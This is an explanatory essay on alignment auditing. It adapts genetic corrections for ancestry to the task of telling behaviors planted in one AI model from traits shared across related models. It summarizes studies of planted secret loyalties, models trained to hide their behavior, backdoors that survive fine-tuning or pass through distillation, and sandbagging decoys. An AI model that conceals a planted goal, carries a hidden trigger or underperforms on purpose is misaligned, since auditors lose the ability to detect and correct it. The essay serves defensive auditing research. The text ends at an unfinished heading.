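# Telling a behavior planted in one AI model from traits common to related models: what corrections for genetic ancestry can offer

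## How shared ancestry creates false associations

Alignment auditing is the search for hidden or unintended behaviors in an AI model. An auditor who finds that a language model gives odd answers on some subject has to work out where the behavior came from. Someone may have trained it into that one model on purpose. But many language models descend from other models or learned from much the same text, and related models tend to behave alike, so the whole family may give the same odd answers. Human geneticists have worked on a similar problem for decades. People with common ancestors share both genetic variants and ways of life, so a harmless variant can look like the cause of a trait. Geneticists have several corrections for this error, but no published study appears to have applied the full set to models with planted behaviors. Most of what is said here about their use in auditing is therefore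 inferred by analogy.

### A suspect model

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for testing auditing methods. Each is a copy of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, with one of 14 behaviors trained into it. Four have a "secret loyalty" to Russia and subtly favor its geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The team produced this behavior by training either on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrated it, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Further training made the models less likely to disclose the behavior when asked.

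An auditor who receives one of these four models without the answer key may notice, after asking enough questions about foreign policy, that its answers lean one way. The auditor cannot tell from those answers alone whether Llama 3.3 leaned the same way before anyone modified it.

Sheshadri and colleagues could compare their modified models with the original Llama. For each planted behavior, they generated 50 scenarios to bring it out, had another language model score the responses, and counted how often the behavior clearly appeared. All 56 modified models showed their planted behavior more strongly than the original did. But the team did not remove the odd tendencies that Llama already had. They warn that an auditor may find problematic behaviors that the team did not plant, which makes it harder to say who has won an auditing exercise.

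A base model is a trained model that people train further to make later versions, and each later version is a fine-tune. The base model in this case is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, although Meta had already trained it to follow instructions and some writers keep the term for a model at an earlier stage. Fine-tunes of the same base model are sibling models.

A planted behavior is one that somebody deliberately trained into a model or its ancestor without disclosing it. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In another AuditBench behavior, which works much like a backdoor, the model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally. A quirk is an unusual tendency of one model, such as constant flattery, that needs no secret trigger. It can be planted or accidental. A background trait is a behavior common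 to a family of models, or to most models, whatever its origin. These categories overlap. For example, if someone had planted the Russian preference in Llama itself, it could have passed to the fine-tunes and become a background trait of the family.

### What a genetic association study does

Human DNA differs between people at millions of positions, and a variant is one of the forms found at such a position. People carry two copies of most of their DNA, so a geneticist can record each person's count of a given variant as 0, 1 or 2, as Pritchard (2024) does in *Population structure*. A trait is anything measurable about a person, such as a diagnosis or height. An association study tests whether a variant and a trait are correlated across many people.

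For a disease the test can be very simple. Lander and Schork (1994), in *Genetic Dissection of Complex Traits*, describe it as a comparison of unrelated patients and healthy controls in a table with two rows and two columns: carriers and non-carriers, affected and unaffected. They cite the variant HLA-B27, which 90% of patients with ankylosing spondylitis (an inflammatory disease of the spine) carry, against 9% of the general population. For a trait on a scale, such as height, geneticists fit a line instead:

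trait = a + b × (number of copies) + error

and test whether the slope b differs from zero. A genome-wide study repeats this for each variant in turn.

Running many tests can produce false positives by chance. In Lander and Schork's example, testing 100 positions with six variants each amounts to about 500 independent tests. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%, each test must reach a significance level of 0.05/500, or 0.0001.

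A stricter threshold protects against chance associations but not against those created by ancestry, which is why Lander and Schork say that an association on its own implies very little about a disease. The variant may cause the disease, or it may sit near the real cause on the same stretch of DNA, so that people usually inherit the two together. The association may also be an artifact of mixing groups with different ancestry.

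### The chopsticks example

To illustrate the artifact, Lander and Schork imagined a geneticist in San Francisco who tests whether the ability to eat with chopsticks is associated with the HLA complex, a group of immune-system genes. The geneticist finds an association with the variant HLA-A1, which Lander and Schork attribute only to the variant being more common among Asians than among Caucasians. They gave no figures, but an invented example shows the arithmetic.

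Two hypothetical populations have 1,000 people each. In the first, 80% carry a genetic variant and 90% use chopsticks. In the second, 20% carry it and 10% use chopsticks. Within each population, carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to use chopsticks.

| Group | Use chopsticks | Do not | Share who use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population, carriers | 720 | 80 | 90% |
| First population, non-carriers | 180 | 20 | 90% |
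| Second population, carriers | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Second population, non-carriers | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| Both together, carriers | 740 | 260 | 74% |
| Both together, non-carriers | 260 | 740 | 26% |

In the pooled sample, 74% of carriers use chopsticks, compared with 26% of non-carriers, even though the variant has no effect. Most carriers come from the first population, where nearly everyone is raised to use chopsticks, so carrying the variant is a clue to which population a person comes from.

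The size of the false association follows from two differences. Write p₁ and p₂ for the share of carriers in each population, and q₁ and q₂ for the share of chopstick users. With populations of equal size, the covariance between variant and trait in the pooled sample is

¼ (p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂) = ¼ × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.12.

Dividing by the variance of carrier status, 0.25, gives 0.48, which is the gap between 74% and 26%. If the populations had the same share of carriers, or the same share of chopstick users, the product would be zero and there would be no association.

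Geneticists call this error population stratification, a false association between a genetic variant and a trait that arises because subgroups differ in both. The essay *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* attributes it to a difference in variant frequencies combined with a difference in environment that affects the trait. The environment is a confounder, a factor that makes two things look causally linked because it influences both, or influences one and is correlated with the other.

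Collecting more data makes the false association look stronger. A standard chi-squared test on the pooled table gives a value of about 461, where anything above 4 is significant at the 5% level, and ten times as many people would multiply that value by ten. Repeating the study does not help either. In *Beware the chopsticks gene*, Hamer and Sirota (2000) retold the story with a researcher who finds the same marker at a second university and announces the "SUSHI" gene, and nobody sees the mistake for two years. The second university had the same mix of students, so the replication reproduced the confounding.

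Hamer and Sirota called the story apocryphal, and said that people often blamed stratification for failed replications while almost nobody had proved it in a particular case. But Lander and Schork describe a real example among the Pima, a Native American people with a high rate of type II diabetes. A variant at a locus called Gm seemed to protect against the disease. Researchers later traced the association to differences in European ancestry within the tribe. Members with more of it were more likely to carry the variant and less likely to develop diabetes. A much larger case came to light in 2019. Geneticists had believed for about a decade that natural selection had recently changed the height of Europeans, but stratification explained all or nearly all of the evidence.

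Stratification can also hide a real effect, as Hamer and Sirota point out. For example, a different variant might be carried by 80% of the first population and 20% of the second, and raise the chance of some trait by 20 percentage points in both. In the first population, 40% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers have the trait. In the second, where the trait is more common for other reasons, 70% of carriers and 50% of non-carriers have it. When the two populations are pooled, the figures are 46% and 44%, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 2.

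### From people to models

In the analogy to AI models, a model's training history corresponds to ancestry, a training intervention or the weight change it produces to a genetic variant, and a measured behavior to a trait.

The pattern in the chopsticks table can also appear among AI models. Suppose there are 1,000 fine-tunes of one base model and 1,000 of another. Developers used a certain dataset for 80% of the first family and 20% of the second. The first base model also tended to flatter users, and 90% of its fine-tunes still do, compared with 10% of the second family. Across all 2,000 models, 74% of those trained on the dataset flatter users, compared with 26% of the rest. An analyst who ignored the families would wrongly conclude that the dataset causes flattery, even though within each family the models flatter at the same rate with or without it.

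The parallel is imperfect in a way that helps the auditor. Parents pass on chopstick use through upbringing, not genes, whereas a fine-tuned model typically starts from its parent's weights and inherits the flattery with them. If the parent model still exists, an auditor can test it directly. A researcher can also copy a model and apply a single intervention to the copy, which nobody can do with people.

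### Three questions an auditor may ask

An association study tests whether a training intervention goes with a behavior across many models, which requires a large collection of models with known training histories. AuditBench allows a small version of such a study. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator various tools and measured how often it identified the planted behavior. Averaged across tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned their behavior from invented documents, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which had learned from transcripts and gone through a tougher form of training against disclosure. Differences in ancestry cannot explain this gap because all these models came from the same base model, but they could explain a similar gap among models collected from the internet.

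An auditor may instead ask whether one suspect model deviates from a reference set, which can be its relatives or other models. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a comparison for DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to DeepSeek-R1 and a group of baseline models, and DeepSeek-R1 deviated more than the baselines in all ten categories of question. It did not stand out on sensitive topics in US politics. Most of the baselines came from Western developers, and the researchers acknowledge that a different reference set, such as Eastern models, could have changed the result.

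A deviation also does not show how the behavior arose. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases under ordinary prompts, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Although this pattern resembles a backdoor, CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that the behavior was a side effect of political training. A smaller Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses behaved similarly, often to a greater degree.

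Other Chinese models may have a related tendency. The OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) summarizes a Booz Allen Hamilton report on four of them, including Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2.5, which wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt presented the user as working for the US government. Because the prompt was different, this finding does not confirm the Tibet result, which one replication attempt failed to reproduce. The replicator, gersonkroiz, cautioned that CrowdStrike had left out many details of the design. The evidence is consistent with a planted behavior, an accidental quirk, a background trait or a measurement error.

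The remaining question is whether a model changed from its parent, and how. Researchers call this comparison model diffing, which *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) defines as comparing two models' internal representations to understand how the models differ. It appeals to auditors because they don't need to know in advance what to look for. They can also compare the models' outputs. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) take ordinary web text and subtract the base model's score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from the fine-tuned model's score. Tokens that repeatedly score higher in the fine-tuned model are clues to what the further training was about. On models with hidden biases, a single pass pointed to roughly a third of the biases.

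Comparing a model with its parent removes much of the problem of shared ancestry, but not all of it, because the two models have the same history up to the point where they diverged. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as a challenge for model diffing that a feature found in a fine-tuned model is hard to attribute to the fine-tuning. The auditor also needs access to the right parent, which the owner of a commercial model may not provide.

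Most auditors look for deviation or change because they start with a particular model. Kocher and colleagues describe an exercise in which auditors received five models, two designed to underperform on certain tasks and three harmless decoys. The auditors classified one of the five correctly. A test designed for hundreds of carriers is of little use in a study that small. If a suspect is the only model that received some secret training, it is alone in the carriers' row of the table, and no calculation can separate the effect of the training from everything else peculiar to that model.

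An auditor can still use genetic corrections in such a case, but for a different purpose. A geneticist estimates how much of a trait is associated with ancestry to remove that part and test the variant. An auditor could use the same estimate to predict how a model with the suspect model's history would ordinarily behave, then examine any behavior the prediction doesn't explain. This use is inferred from genetics, and it depends on whether the available measurements of models capture their ancestry well enough to make the prediction.

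## Why models share behaviors, and what sharing does not prove

An auditor needs to know why models behave alike in order to predict how a model with a given history would ordinarily behave. Two models may descend from the same base model, learn from much of the same text, or go through similar post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One may have trained on the other's outputs, or a developer may have combined their weights. A family label usually records only the shared base model.

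### Descent from one base model

The largest public record of descent is on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models there and drew family trees from the parents that developers declared. The tree starting from IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models over five generations.

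The team compared the models' metadata, short records of things like license, language and task. Two models from the same family tree had more similar records than two models picked at random, but siblings were more alike than parent and child. Random changes would produce the opposite, because two sets of changes would separate two siblings and only one would separate a parent and child. So fine-tunes must tend to change in the same direction from their parents. For example, they often drop other languages and keep English.

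These are similarities between descriptions of models, and behavior may not follow the same pattern. If it does, a behavior that several siblings share but their parent lacks could come from a popular dataset or training recipe.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, studied how much a developer gains by testing many private variants of a model and submitting the best one to a leaderboard. They trained 20 variants of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B using a form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The variants differed in their instruction data, add-on size, training length and random seed. Each answered 15,361 questions from the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and GSM8K (math problems). Yang and Chen then correlated the right and wrong answers of every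 pair of variants. Across the 190 pairs, the correlations ranged from 0.847 to 0.939, with a median of 0.896.

Pairs of models fine-tuned on the same data were only about 0.010 more correlated than other pairs, so the choice of fine-tuning data mattered little. Some of the correlation must come from questions that are easy or hard for nearly every model. For comparison, Yang and Chen estimated a correlation of 0.500 between models from different providers on a public leaderboard, and a median of 0.707 within families, although they used overall scores.

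MMLU supplies 14,042 of the 15,361 questions, so it dominates a correlation pooled over all of them. When Yang and Chen gave the two benchmarks equal weight, as a leaderboard would, the median correlations in their families of ordinary fine-tunes fell to between 0.42 and 0.58, even though the models and their answers were the same. An auditor who builds a behavioral profile (a model's measured responses to a fixed set of prompts) will face the same problem, because siblings can look nearly identical on one set of prompts and only loosely related on another.

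A model can also have more than one parent, because developers sometimes merge models by combining their weights. The merged model may carry a behavior from any of its parents. Laufer and colleagues found that merges were much rarer than other kinds of descent, and left them out of the similarity analysis because a family with merges is no longer a tree. They did not measure whether merged models behave like their parents. A single family label cannot describe a merged model, but a relatedness matrix could, because it records how similar each pair of models is by descent.

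### Similarity between unrelated models

Models with no known common ancestor also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Leaving out correct answers matters because any two accurate models will agree on those. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed on an average of 60% of the questions they both got wrong. Random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

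Common origin explained a small part of this agreement. In the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and having the same base architecture with about 8. Pairs of models with average accuracy that shared neither still agreed roughly 40% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

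Declared origins may also be incomplete. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were directly related. An auditor who relied on declared origins would count them as independent.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found an even weaker role for family. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 questions that require rough numerical estimates, and collected about 2.5 million answers. They measured each error in powers of ten:

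error = log₁₀(estimate) − log₁₀(true value)

and averaged each model's errors on each question. Across questions, these average errors had a mean correlation of 0.827 between models. A few questions with extreme answers inflate that figure, and methods less sensitive to them give 0.64 to 0.67. Pairs from the same family correlated at 0.833 and pairs from different families at 0.825, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.36).

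The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Fortuna and Bertalanič had far fewer models, so they could have missed a modest family effect. They also use "family" more loosely than Yang and Chen do. Their Qwen models share a developer and probably much of their training text, but they range from 3 to 72 billion parameters, so, unlike the 20 variants, they cannot all be fine-tunes of one set of weights.

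### Why a family label cannot account for a universal trait

All 15 models in the estimation study overestimated quantities below a million and underestimated quantities above a billion. To see what a family label can do with a trait like this, split a model's error on a question into three parts:

error = part common to all models + part common to the family + the model's own part

If the parts are uncorrelated and equally variable across models, the correlation between families equals the common part's share of the variance. The correlation within families equals the common part's share plus the family part's share. Taken at face value, correlations of 0.825 between families and 0.833 within them would mean that the common part accounts for 82.5% of the variance, the family part for 0.8% and the model's own part for the remaining 16.7%. This split is only an illustration, and Fortuna and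 Bertalanič did not calculate it.

Adjusting for a family label removes only differences between families, so a trait that is equally strong in every family stays in the baseline. An auditor could cancel that trait by subtracting the average of the suspect model's siblings, but would need models from outside the family to learn whether the canceled behavior belonged to the family or to language models in general.

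The label can also make evidence look stronger than it is. An analyst who treats families as independent would count a behavior found in nine of them as nine separate observations, even though the families' errors are strongly correlated. The effective number of models, meaning the number of independent models that would give the same information, can be much smaller than the number tested.

The source of the common part is harder to identify. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that similar training text, features of the questions, or mistakes in the answer key would each produce it. They flagged 29 questions with possible mistakes, and removing those changed the average error common to the models by only about 5%. The answer key is therefore probably not the main cause, but this does not establish that training text is responsible. Pairs of models from the same generation correlated more strongly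 than other pairs (0.871 versus 0.824), which similar training text might explain.

Post-training may also explain some shared traits. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models from six companies a questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. As a group, the models scored below the average of 5,171 human adults on all four scales. The researchers then gave the same questionnaire to Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training. Before post-training, Llama scored within the human range on the good, safe and alive scales. Afterward, it scored significantly lower on all three. This suggests that post-training caused the change in Llama, but it is weaker evidence about the other eight models, because the team did not test versions of them from before post-training.

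Anthropic had reported that two copies of its Claude model, left to talk to each other, tend to drift into effusive gratitude and abstract spiritual language. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also found this "spiritual bliss" behavior in models from several other companies. Nobody is known to have planted it, and an auditor who had tested only Claude would have taken it for a peculiarity of that model.

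If labels are a poor guide, an auditor can measure similarity directly. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured the similarity of pairs of responses with a file compressor, which saves more space when two texts have patterns in common, and removed the part of the similarity that came from using similar characters. The models also took ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement on wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar text and 0.086 for those with the least. Text similarity therefore predicted shared errors on the benchmarks, but even the least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict.

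### Learning from another model's outputs

Developers often train a smaller or cheaper model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This process, called distillation, is meant to copy the teacher's abilities, but it may also copy the teacher's habits. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass to the student through data that seem unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning.

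*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They keep only the outputs that consist entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on them. The student never receives the instruction about cats, yet when asked for its favorite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

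Cloud and colleagues found that this transfer worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. Their theoretical explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs moves its weights in the other's direction, whatever the outputs are about. Some later results agree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. For instance, Qwen students named cats 2.0% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats, and 1.2% after.

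More recently, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base is not strictly necessary. They used small models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. They trained many students on numbers from a biased teacher, and trained controls on numbers from an unbiased model. They counted the students that favored the teacher's animal more than every control did. The last column of the table gives the typical increase in the probability of naming the animal among those students only.

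| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

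Transfer was statistically detectable in every row, but it was far stronger when teacher and student were the same model. In another form of distillation, the student writes ordinary text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each next token. Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage there, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Most of these experiments used small models that had not been trained as assistants, and all tested simple preferences, so they don't show how often transfer happens in commercial distillation.

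The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. With the system prompt used in training, 50.4% of the student's answers mentioned wolves. Without a system prompt, 12.9% did, close to the original model's 8.9%. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on, although Tang and colleagues obtained it by training all the weights of a small Pythia model.

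Because of subliminal learning, an auditor who reads a model's training data may not find where a behavior came from. Subliminal learning also makes traits shared by related models harder to interpret, because one model can acquire a trait from a sibling after the two have diverged, and the trait then looks as if both inherited it from a common ancestor.

### Planted or accidental, private or shared

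Whether someone planted a behavior and how many models have it are separate questions. All four combinations are possible.

| | Private to one model | Shared by many models |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted** | A secret loyalty trained into a single fine-tune | A backdoor in a base model that its fine-tunes inherit |
| **Accidental** | A skill that one model loses as a side effect of training | A tendency to overestimate small quantities |

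A behavior found in only one model can be somewhat more likely to have been planted than one common to related models, because a person with access to one model may be able to alter only that model. How strong this evidence is depends on how often attackers target base models and how often models share accidental behaviors, and nobody seems to have measured either.

Whether a behavior is shared may be only weak evidence of whether it was planted, as an invented example shows. Suppose that people planted 20 of 1,000 odd behaviors and the other 980 are accidents. A quarter of the planted behaviors and half of the accidents are shared. Then 5 of the 495 shared behaviors are planted, or 1%, compared with 15 of the 505 private ones, or 3%. An auditor who didn't know whether a behavior was shared would have estimated 2%. In this example, a private behavior is three times as likely to be planted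 as a shared one, but 97% of private behaviors are still accidents.

### A poisoned base model

A backdoor in a popular base model is the clearest case of a behavior that is both common and planted. It matters only if the backdoor survives fine-tuning by other developers, which it can. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested this with a backdoored AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on one benchmark and every time on another.

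If someone had planted such a backdoor in the base of a tree like Granite's, as many as 146 later models could carry it. A suspect model from that tree would match its siblings and its parent, and an auditor who subtracted the family's usual behavior would subtract the backdoor too. Comparison with other families could show that the behavior belongs to this line of descent (a lineage effect), but not which step introduced it or whether anyone intended it. Even that comparison assumes the auditor has found the trigger, because every model in the tree looks normal without it.

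The descendants may not even stay alike. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in the model Qwen3-8B. One type makes the agent do something harmful, such as transferring money, when a place such as Reykjavik is mentioned. They then trained in a second backdoor, with a different trigger and action, to see whether it would overwrite the first. It erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the first backdoor survived wholly or partly, or the old trigger began to set off the new action. Further training the model to behave normally when the second trigger appeared removed almost all the surviving backdoors.

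This later training was a deliberate defense, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary fine-tuning. But the results show that several models could inherit one backdoor and end up behaving differently. An auditor who looked for an identical response in every related model could miss the common origin.

### A training accident

Yang and Chen's experiments also produced a drop in mathematics scores that nobody planted. Alongside the 20 larger variants, they fine-tuned ten variants of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same public instruction data. The original model solved 63% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, while the fine-tuned variants solved between 14% and 41%. The variants gave readable answers to at least 80% of the problems, so missing answers can't explain the whole drop.

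An auditor who received just one of these variants might well suspect sabotage. Its score would be far below its parent's, and people do build models that underperform on purpose, as in the auditing exercise that Kocher and colleagues describe. The variant would stand out if the reference set held only the parent and some unrelated models, but it would look ordinary if the set also included the other nine variants.

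The second comparison happens to give the right answer here, but it would not always do so. If somebody had tampered with the instruction data to damage the models' arithmetic, all ten variants could have shown the same decline. Yang and Chen know the actual decline was accidental because they ran the training themselves.

### A quirk copied through distillation

Distillation can carry a behavior from one model family into another. CrowdStrike tested a smaller Llama model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. Because the model's weights come from Llama, an auditor would naturally compare it with other Llama models. Any tendency to write insecure code that it had learned from DeepSeek-R1 would then look unique to it, even though the developer of the distilled model had planted nothing.

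Even a backdoor can pass from teacher to student this way without appearing in the training data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. They then trained students from the same base model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. The teacher's rate was 95.5%, so the students' backdoor was much weaker, and an auditor might dismiss it as noise. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student may also become more likely to show a related trait as well as the teacher's own.

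A matching behavior in teacher and student also does not prove that the student learned it from the teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in teachers from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families that made them refuse any request containing the letters "tq". They then trained smaller students from the same families on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. For comparison, they trained other students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the ordinary prompts and the fixed refusal for those with the trigger.

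Each model's score was how often it refused after "tq" minus how often it refused after six other two-letter strings, so a perfectly specific backdoor would score 1. When the trigger came at the end of the request, the Llama students scored 0.910 with a teacher and 0.886 without one, and the Gemma students scored 0.805 and 0.771. The Llama and Gemma students could learn almost all of the backdoor from the poisoned examples alone. The Qwen students scored 0.513 with a teacher but only 0.013 without one.

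An auditor who saw only the Llama teacher and its student would probably conclude that the student had inherited the backdoor, even though the training data alone could have produced it. One clue was that the Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in a request, while their students responded only when it came at the end, as it had in the students' training data. Sumit and colleagues therefore recommend testing the trigger in several positions and training a second student on the same prompts without the teacher.

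## Comparing a suspect with a reference set

An auditor who can only question a suspect model can still compare its answers with those of other models. The result depends heavily on which models the auditor chooses, as an invented example with twelve models shows.

### Twelve models in three families

The twelve models are fine-tunes of three base models, A, B and C. The auditor measures how often each one shows an odd behavior, such as praising a certain company unprompted.

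| Models | Rate of the behavior | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Family B | 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Family C, without the suspect | 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 | 0.20 |
| The suspect, also from family C | 0.40 | |

The suspect shows the behavior twice as often as its siblings, but it is near the middle of the whole collection. To measure how unusual it is, the auditor can divide its distance from the average of the reference set by the standard error of that distance:

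score = (suspect's rate − reference average) / (s × √(1 + 1/n))

Here n is the number of reference models and s is the standard deviation of their rates. The 1 under the square root accounts for the suspect's own variation, and the 1/n accounts for uncertainty in the reference models' average rate.

Against all 11 other models, the average is 0.345, s is 0.202, and the suspect scores about 0.26, which is too low to draw an auditor's attention. Including Family A raises the average and makes the spread so wide that almost any rate would seem normal.

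The suspect is 0.20 above the average of its three siblings. Three models are too few to estimate a spread well, so the auditor can pool the families, assuming that fine-tunes vary by about the same amount in each. The squared deviations of the 11 models from their own family averages add up to 0.0024. Dividing by 8 (11 models minus three averages) and taking the square root gives s = 0.0173, and the suspect scores 10. If fine-tunes were normally distributed, chance would produce a score that far from zero less than 0.001% of the time. Without pooling, the score would be 8.7, and chance would produce one that extreme about 1.3% of the time.

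Real measurements would be noisier. If the auditor tested a model with a true rate of 0.20 on 100 randomly chosen prompts, the measured rate would have a standard error of 0.04, more than twice the spread within these families. The auditor would need over 500 prompts per model to reduce the standard error to that spread.

The choice of reference set can also make an ordinary model look suspicious. A family A model with a rate of 0.60 scores about 23 against the seven unsuspected models in B and C, but zero against its siblings.

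The remedy is to stratify the comparison, or make it separately within each known group. (Confusingly, "population stratification" is the name of the problem this solves.) In the chopsticks example, comparing carriers with non-carriers from the same population removed the false association. Geneticists can do something similar when they don't know the groups. Devlin, Roeder and Wasserman describe one such method, structured association, in *Genomic control, a new approach to genetic-based association studies*. It uses many genetic markers to estimate the probability that each person belongs to each subpopulation, then tests for association within the subpopulations.

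Stratifying by family works only if the family labels are right and the auditor can test siblings of the suspect. It also hides any behavior planted in the family's base model. If the suspect's behavior had been planted in family A's base model, the comparison with B and C would still give a score of 23. A harmless trait of the family would get the same score, so an auditor needs to compare the suspect both with its siblings and with other families.

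### Genomic control

Another correction doesn't require the analyst to know the groups. Devlin and Roeder (1999), in *Genomic Control for Association Studies*, pointed out that patients with the same genetic disease are often distant relatives, because they may have inherited it from a common ancestor. Relatives tend to carry the same variants, so chance differences between patients and controls can be larger than a standard test allows for.

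Suppose a study has R patients and R controls, and F is the average correlation between gene copies drawn from two people in the same group. When F is small, the test statistic for a harmless variant is too large, on average, by a factor of about

λ = 1 + F × (2R − 1).

Very distant relationships can cause serious errors in a large study. If the patients are as closely related as fourth cousins, their correlation is about 0.001, and if the controls are unrelated, F averages 0.0005. λ is then about 2 with 1,000 people in each group and about 3 with 2,000.

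This λ, called the inflation factor, is the same for every variant, so analysts can estimate it from variants that have nothing to do with the disease. For a harmless variant in a sample of unrelated people, the standard test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a median of about 0.455. The analyst tests many presumably harmless variants and calculates

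λ = median test statistic / 0.455,

then divides the test statistic of every variant by λ. For example, if the median is 0.91, λ is 2 and every statistic is halved. The median is a good choice because a few real associations among the variants barely change it. Devlin and Roeder's test statistic is the square of a z score, so an analyst who works with z scores divides them by √λ, as *On the impact of relatedness on SNP association analysis* explains.

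Devlin and Roeder tested the idea on simulated data with 100,000 variants, ten of which affected the disease. The data included 1,000 patients, about as closely related to each other as second cousins, and 1,000 almost unrelated controls. A standard test found all ten real variants but also flagged an average of 14,125 harmless ones, despite a strict threshold that accounted for the number of tests. A Bayesian version of genomic control flagged an average of 0.32 harmless variants but found only 5.3 of the ten real ones, because it prevents false positives by shrinking every result, including those for real variants.

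In an audit, behaviors could take the place of variants, though this use is inferred from genetics. An auditor could score the suspect on 50 behaviors that nobody has reason to worry about, estimate λ from those scores, and use it to correct the score for the suspicious behavior. If the median squared score were 4.55, λ would be 10, and a score of 10 would fall to 3.2. The figure of 50 comes from Devlin and colleagues, who report that the method performed well in simulations with 50 harmless variants but tended to overcorrect with 20.

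The main assumption is that inflation is about the same for every test. This is plausible for distant relatives, whose relationship affects their whole genome, but less so for a sample that mixes populations, because some variants differ much more between populations than others. *Performance of model-based multifactor dimensionality reduction methods for epistasis detection* credits Price and colleagues with the objection that using a single correction factor can then reduce the test's power.

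The assumption seems even weaker for language models. Post-training can change how a model handles political questions without changing its arithmetic, so two families may match on 49 behaviors and differ greatly on the fiftieth. If A, B and C differed only in the odd behavior, λ would be close to 1, and the ordinary A model would keep its score of 23. Devlin and colleagues warn that genomic control similarly gives too little protection when natural selection has strongly favored the tested variant in one subpopulation. A developer who trains a whole family to behave in a certain way creates much the same problem.

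Genomic control can also correct too much. According to *An Overview of Strategies for Detecting Genotype-Phenotype Associations Across Ancestrally Diverse Populations*, λ can exceed 1 in a large study because many variants have small real effects on the trait. Fine-tuning may likewise change dozens of behaviors slightly. These real changes would give the auditor a large λ, and the auditor might then dismiss the planted behavior.

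### A comparison of eight deployed models

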